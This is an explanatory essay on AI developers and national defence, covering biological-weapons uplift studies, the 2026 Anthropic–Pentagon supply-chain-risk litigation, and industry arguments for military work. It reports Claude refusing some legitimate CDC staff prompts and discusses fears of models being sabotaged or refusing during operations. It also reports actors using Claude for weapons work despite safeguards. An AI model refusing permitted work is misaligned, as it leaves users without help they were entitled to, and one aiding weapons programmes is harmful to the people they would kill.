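# Should AI developers support national defence? The debate and the evidence on AI and biological weapons

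## Biological uplift, defence work and how the two questions meet

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, says that several of these companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make biological weapons. Governments want the same models for defence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements with the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.

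Developers therefore face two questions: how much their models help somebody who wants to cause an outbreak, and how far they should make those models available to a state. People often treat these as one question, partly because the terms are unfamiliar.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. A model that gives an alarming answer provides no uplift if a search engine would have given the same answer as quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological security and recommends pairing them with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

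In an invented example, a researcher gives a harmless laboratory task to 200 people who have never worked in a laboratory. Half may use only the internet, and 10 of those 100 finish. The other half may also use an AI model, and 15 finish. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The researcher then gives trained scientists a harder task, and their success rate rises from 60% without the model to 72% with it. The scientists gained more in percentage points (12 against 5) but less as a ratio (1.2 against 1.5), so either group could truthfully be described as the one the model helped more. With only 100 novices in each group, chance could also easily produce a gap like 15 against 10. The novices' result is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14.

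Researchers running real studies also cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, because doing so would risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They use harmless stand-ins instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the stand-in resembles the dangerous work closely enough.

How much uplift a model provides depends on the user, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, want evaluators to report it separately for each kind of user. Novices, who have no laboratory training, mainly gain information and help with problems, and still have to do the physical work. People with a university grounding in biology may gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and recognise bad answers. Trained specialists tend to gain speed and breadth in work they could already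 do. State programmes start from such a high level that a model may add little in relative terms, but a small improvement can count for more there because a state can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities.

These differences matter for policy because uplift to novices would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while uplift to experts and states would strengthen a much smaller number of more capable actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over which effect is larger and notes that much of the data on state actors is classified.

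### What stands between knowledge and a weapon

Biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge, equipment and methods can be used for good or harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts biology with nuclear technology. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological materials are naturally abundant and much of the equipment is ordinary.

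AI models for biology are dual use in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in drug development. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported that the company warned in the same announcement that such abilities could help bad actors develop biological weapons. Anthropic does not offer these abilities for general access in its most capable model. A developer who blocks a whole subject blocks vaccine researchers along with attackers. The two differ in purpose, which a developer can rarely establish from the wording of a question.

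Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words, such as a baker's feel for dough. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, think that people untrained in biology are usually held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. They use the term "real uplift" only for cases where a model enables a beginner to perform a complex task competently in an actual laboratory. While preparing their pilot study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A later model, used through text, seemed to fix this problem, although volunteers complained about having to sift through its long answers.

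The barrier is real but may be weakening, and researchers disagree about how much of it remains. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution are still substantial obstacles. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users.

Besides skill, a would-be attacker needs materials, some of which governments regulate, and a suitably equipped place to work. The project also takes time, and each extra month or helper makes it harder to keep secret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in 2024 that lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex. States have had far greater means, and the Soviet Union ran a very large programme. But the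 think tank considered large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

Well-informed people read the same evidence so differently partly because an attacker must overcome several obstacles, and the chances of overcoming each one multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody has a 20% chance of mastering the science and a 1% chance of getting past everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.2%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%. Some readers will notice that the attempt still almost certainly fails, while others will notice that the chance of success has quadrupled and that some attempts could kill a great many people.

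Defenders can also act at each of these obstacles. In August 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed nine measures, which Owens describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

### What the law forbids

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* page lists 189 states parties. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Under the Convention, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. They also undertake not to help anyone else acquire such weapons,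 and they must enforce the ban within their own territory. Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, so the treaty also protects beneficial dual-use research. It has no inspection system to verify that members comply.

The United States put the ban into its criminal law with the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*. The Senate passed the bill in November 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 22 May 1990, declaring that the country had renounced these weapons (Bush, 1990). Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for knowingly making, obtaining or keeping a pathogen or toxin as a weapon, or equipment for spreading one. The same penalty applies to anyone who knowingly helps another country or an organisation to do this. Congress widened the offence in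 1996 to include attempts, threats and conspiracies. In 2001 it added a lesser crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for knowingly possessing agents of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

The statute draws its line at purpose. Protective work, genuine research and other peaceful activity remain lawful, and that is where biodefence belongs: the work of detecting, preventing, tracing and treating outbreaks, including deliberate ones. Section 175 contains no exemption for government work as such. (A neighbouring section, which bars certain people from possessing listed agents, does exempt authorised government activity.)

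No party to this debate is asking developers to help make biological weapons. Even a contract that let the Pentagon use a model for "all lawful purposes", the term at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic, would not allow this. The parties disagree about who controls a technology that might help somebody else make such weapons. Criminal law gives little guidance on that question because it punishes people who act knowingly, which does not describe a developer whose model a stranger has misused.

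### What "supporting national defence" can mean

Support for national defence covers activities with very little in common. Safety testing with government is at one end of the range. In the Los Alamos pilot, for example, national laboratory staff used volunteers to test a commercial model, OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Sharing threat information is close to this. Developers already report that attackers, some linked to states, are using their models in cyber operations.

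The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to work with industry on disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. It also recommends investment in tracing the source of an outbreak and in evaluating AI models. Much of this is public health work, and a developer could do it without supplying anything to a combat unit.

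The Pentagon also uses AI for office work, giving its personnel access to AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Other uses are closer to operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

Targeting and weapons are at the far end of the range. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* includes AI-powered swarms, agents for managing battles and faster conversion of intelligence into weapons. In its fuller announcement, the Department describes one project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

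A developer can accept some of these activities and refuse others, and most positions in the debate amount to a choice of where to stop. Anthropic accepted many of the activities but had two red lines, uses it refuses to permit for any customer. These were mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human. Amodei conceded that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that current models are too unreliable to power them.

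The contract dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and neither red line concerns biology. The question of biological uplift matters most for testing, threat sharing and biodefence, the least contested forms of cooperation. It is connected to the question of defence work mainly through an argument about power, which assumes that these models are, or soon will be, dangerous enough to matter to the security of states.

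### Two inferences from one premise

Amodei has done as much as anyone to spread that premise. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that most people with the motive to cause a plague have so far lacked the ability. A model with expert knowledge could give it to them.

The biological danger can be used to argue that developers should work closely with the state. The mild version of this argument is that governments hold classified intelligence about weapons programmes and can authorise tests that a company could not lawfully run alone, so a developer that takes the danger seriously needs their help even to measure it. Ben Thompson draws a much stronger conclusion in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North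 Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that no government would let a private company build something like a nuclear weapon and then dictate terms to the military. He concedes that current models do not rival the US military, and bases his argument on where AI is heading. He separately argues on democratic grounds that voters, who can remove a president, have no way to remove Amodei.

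In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith imagines an angry teenager who uses an AI agent to obtain a deadly virus. He concludes that the state must keep its monopoly on force and that it should regulate AI agents as weapons. These conclusions need different support. The teenager is dangerous because the public has access to the model, and a contract that gives the Pentagon wider use of it doesn't change that. The example is a good argument for licensing, testing and monitoring, but a weaker one for letting the military use a model without the supplier's limits.

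The other inference from the same premise is that developers should keep control of how others use the technology. Its supporters point out that the developer knows best where a model is unreliable, and that the law was written for weaker tools. Amodei leaves military decisions to the Pentagon and asks for exceptions only in a narrow set of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his underlying rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Robert Wiblin, answering Thompson's side, argues that people may weigh who ought to decide against what the decision would produce. The inference is weak on legitimacy, because knowing that a technology is dangerous does not give an unelected executive the right to decide what an elected government does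 with it. A government that dislikes one supplier's limits can also turn to another.

Amodei holds part of each view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory outside testing of powerful models for biological and three other risks, with government power to block the release of models that fail. He would limit that power to those four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism.

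The evidence on biology can strengthen or weaken either inference. If models give novices little real uplift, the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons loses its most vivid civilian example. If trained scientists and state programmes gain more, working closely with a state could create biological risk as well as protect against it. The claim that developers should keep control of the technology depends heavily on their safeguards, since a company that cannot stop a determined user from getting dangerous help is hard to trust with that control.

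## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted, and eleven days later it sued the government in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, has since ruled for the company, and an appeals court in Washington has ruled for the Pentagon. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree about why the government acted as it did and how closely a court may examine its reasons.

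### From first use to refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used it "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security users and supplied through partner companies. Pentagon officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support projects classified up to Top Secret. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

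Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 these allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always included the two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The red lines existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into the model. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. Anthropic could not read the scores, and they had no effect on the model's behaviour.

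In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed defence of the two red lines. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

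Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in a statement that the government did not contest. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He did not suggest that the models were insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

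Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the access requested. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards reported in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

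### Two designations under two statutes

On 2 March, after the announcement, Michael completed a four-page memorandum, which is the only analysis of the risk in the San Francisco record. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also cited the company's contract demands, its statements to the press, and one of its executives having questioned a military use of Claude. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

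Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors' work.

Hegseth used two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2011 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It is meant to prevent an "adversary" from sabotaging such a system, planting harmful functions in it or otherwise undermining it. The secretary must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

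The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whereas the older statute requires an adversary. Section 4713 is rarely used, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the government typically gives the label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

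The use of two statutes split the litigation between two courts. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but must take a challenge under the 2018 Act directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed in both courts, in San Francisco and Washington, on 9 March. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the Washington case was therefore never an appeal from the San Francisco one. The San Francisco case also covered the two orders of 27 February, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act.

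### San Francisco: unlawful retaliation

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the two February orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. In her opinion, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote, for example, that the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website under Trump's ban, and that a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not be a defence contractor under Hegseth's. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

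Anthropic had told her that the measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, though the government offered no evidence against them.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that asking questions or insisting on a contract clause does not make a supplier an adversary, and that otherwise a secretary could apply the label to any vendor he found difficult. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He told Congress that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered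 one. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The government's factual case weakened between March and the summer. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that a model is fixed once delivered, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. A week later Michael wrote only about the danger in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a new version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same if they wanted to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument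 was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin traced the distrust to Anthropic's speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that positions taken in a contract negotiation are not protected speech, and that the government would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently.

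She rejected both arguments. The red lines had been in place for two years while officials cleared and praised the company, and nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. In April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how agencies might use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

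Courts allow the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over the public's. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because cutting a company off from private customers goes far beyond managing a contract, and that the government would fail the test even if it did. Her finding is best supported for the two February orders. Trump's post called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and the government did not argue that the law allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. The finding is more debatable for the designation alone, since a buyer may honestly distrust a supplier that has just refused its terms.

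Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to answer the allegations first. An answer could have cleared up Michael's mistake about access to deployed models. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court had required the Pentagon to give notice before such a listing unless it could show urgency, and Lin saw no urgency in Anthropic's case.

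Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but held that no amount of deference could make up for the lack of a reason to suspect sabotage. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

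Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, from groups that included former military leaders, civil liberties organisations and employees of OpenAI and Google.

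### Washington: within the secretary's authority

On 8 April the Washington panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and they asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

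At the argument on 19 May, two of the judges seemed concerned about a danger other than sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable", whatever the company intended. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both also doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement about reducing the risk. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged the 3 June decision too, and the court joined the two cases.

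On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

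The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal to give up its red lines, and that refusal could explain what Hegseth did even without the company's public criticism. On deference, Katsas held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Act or the Constitution.

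Henderson dissented. At the argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported. According to an online case summary, Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not" by mistake, because that was the Pentagon's position and it fits poorly with both her dissent and her earlier remark.

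The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were judging different measures under different laws. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order cutting Anthropic off from private companies, and she treated their breadth as evidence that the government wanted to punish the company. The Washington judges reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

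Lin and the majority still disagree over what counts as a risk. For Lin it had to be a risk of deliberate, hidden interference, and there was no evidence of one. The majority also counted the chance that a model might fail or refuse at a bad moment because of how its maker had built it. That worry is reasonable, because testing cannot cover every situation and the company that trains a model largely decides what it will refuse. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and Anthropic's two red lines were contract clauses that could not shut anything down. The majority made a stronger case for deferring to the secretary than for considering Claude unusually dangerous.

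CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the related objection that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their own status. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a panel of three. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. His evidence is thin, consisting of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold at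 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, because both sides wanted to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude elsewhere in its business, and most civilian agencies can use it too.

### Refusals at a health agency

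Biological weapons play no part in either court's reported reasoning, but the San Francisco record mentions a health agency. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. An email in the negotiating record, dated early 2026 or shortly before, describes the problem as "now almost resolved". Anthropic said it had worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

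The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this episode as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin gave it little weight. She found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the solution.

Her account in the Northern District of California order omits the content of the prompts, so it does not establish that Claude refused biological questions. Safeguards against biological misuse are an obvious possible cause, because staff at a disease agency have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. If they were the cause, the episode is a small case of the dual-use problem. It would also connect the majority's worry about "overly constrained" models to biology more closely than the two red lines do, since a filter on questions about pathogens is also a constraint.

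## The case for supporting national defence

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the terms on which the company would supply the military, but neither doubted that it should. Several technology companies have published arguments for supplying the military. The most forceful is *The Technological Republic* (2025) by Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to defence and intelligence agencies, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book that drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The companies differ in tone and in how far they go, but their arguments fit together into five steps.

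### The argument in five steps

1. Advanced AI will shape military power. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a state with 100 million such minds, which assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, adds that a government could put a model's new military abilities into the field within weeks.

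2. Authoritarian states will use it whatever firms in democracies do. "They will proceed," write Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, about America's adversaries. Anthropic offers evidence from China, whose military already buys commercial Chinese models. These include models from the developer DeepSeek, which it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support offensive cyber operations.

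3. Democracies therefore need it to deter attack and defend themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the alternatives and finds them inadequate. Nuclear weapons may not deter a state whose AI could locate missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Defences against drones and cyber attacks will need AI as capable as the attacker's. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so a rival might never close an early gap. Amodei had proposed a strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself.

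4. Only a few firms can supply it. Karp and Zamiska observe that the American state once pursued breakthroughs on the scale of the atomic bomb and the internet, and has since left the next ones to private companies. A government without a frontier model of its own has to obtain one from the handful of companies that can afford to train them.

5. Those firms therefore have a duty to help. The engineers of Silicon Valley have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation", in the words of Karp and Zamiska, because they owe a moral debt to the country that made their rise possible.

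Of these companies' leaders, only Karp and Zamiska state the last step so strongly. Amodei writes that Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to the intelligence and defence services of the United States and its democratic allies. In its July 2026 national security principles, OpenAI describes a "practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions but says that its duty is to all of humanity. It warns that the balance of power could turn against democratic government if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI and the United States and its allies do not. Google's February 2025 statement *Responsible AI* says that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

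Both OpenAI and Google have loosened their policies while making this argument. In 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's revised principles omitted his promises. Google now commits to respecting international law and judging whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh its risks. OpenAI (2024) said in a statement on national security that its policies prohibited using its models to harm people or develop weapons. Its 2026 principles permit some offensive military operations and, after closer scrutiny, some uses in targeting, but still exclude mass domestic surveillance and any use of force without appropriate human judgement.

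The companies have a financial interest in the conclusion. Palantir earns much of its revenue from defence and intelligence customers. OpenAI has a programme for foreign governments that aims to build a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* points out that the company is also inviting those governments into its data centre project and joint funds for start-ups. These interests are a reason to check the steps of the argument carefully, but they don't make any of them false.

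People outside the companies have also argued that democracies should lead in AI. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to start working very hard with its allies to secure an advantage in frontier AI. They are not wholly independent of the companies, since one of the four, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, and Amodei thanks two of the others for comments on drafts of *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

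### The biological version

The danger of biological weapons gives developers a more specific reason to work with the state. Governments hold classified intelligence that companies lack, such as information on groups trying to obtain pathogens. Amodei wants police and intelligence agencies in democracies to work together more closely on such threats, including terrorists' efforts to build biological weapons with AI. A company also cannot deter a state programme, because it cannot retaliate, impose sanctions or negotiate a treaty.

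A company that believes its product could help someone kill millions also has reason to bring in the government early, before the danger is beyond its control. Amodei explains that one company's caution is not enough, because a competitor can save money by leaving out safeguards while the public bears the risk. Anthropic's safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers, make up close to 5% of the cost of serving users for some models. A law can remove the temptation to leave them out for every company at once.

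Amodei expects little from medical defences for now, because an infection spreads by itself while a government has to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large populations very quickly. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) is more hopeful and lists biological security among the areas where AI can give defenders a meaningful advantage. Either view supports cooperation with governments. If defenders cannot catch up after an attack, prevention matters more, and governments do much of it. If AI can help defenders, public health and biodefence agencies need access to it.

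The point about deterrence is weaker than the other two. Deterrence works on a government that others can identify as the attacker and that has something to lose. A threat of retaliation may not deter the disturbed individuals Amodei particularly worries about.

Rivalry with autocracies is also a poor basis for policy on biological weapons. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks that biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. If he is right, democratic governments should be negotiating on this subject with the same states that the general argument treats as adversaries. A developer can help by sharing what it knows about the risk, without strengthening anyone's armed forces.

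### Who has sought these models for weapons work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains some direct evidence that adversaries want American models. It describes six cases in which people used Claude to develop conventional weapons or to gather information and goods for weapons programmes.

| Country | Work | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Software for guided rockets and missiles | A weapons cell in the north of the country |
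| China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Probably someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
| China | Software for planning the suppression of air defences | A defence researcher linked to military research institutions |
| China | Public information on foreign directed-energy weapons | A self-described defence intelligence writer |
| Russia | Software for an autonomous drone swarm | Probably a small freelance team |
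| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |

The cases show that people who work on weapons in or for these countries find Claude useful. They are weaker evidence about governments, because Anthropic concluded that the drone team was not a Russian state body and could not verify the team's claims of state funding. It also could not attribute the anti-torpedo work to a specific organisation. Anthropic selected these cases as among the most notable it had found, and they support its campaign for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

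These cases also provide some present-day evidence for the claim about military power, which otherwise relies on forecasts. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. In these cases, versions of Claude weaker than Anthropic's best were already doing the work of programmers, analysts and clerks. The results were mixed. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. But Anthropic's tests show consistent progress by its models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks.

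The evidence fits less well with the claim that adversaries will go ahead "whatever democratic firms do". All six actors were using an American company's product against its rules, so that company's decisions affected what they could achieve. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni cell's requests, and the company banned the accounts it linked to weapons work. The bans may not have ended that work, because the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that does not need Claude, and the Chinese researcher working on air defences was running another model on an internal network. A developer can slow such users but probably can't stop them. It can do this without selling anything to the Pentagon, so the cases better support keeping hostile users out than supplying a friendly army.

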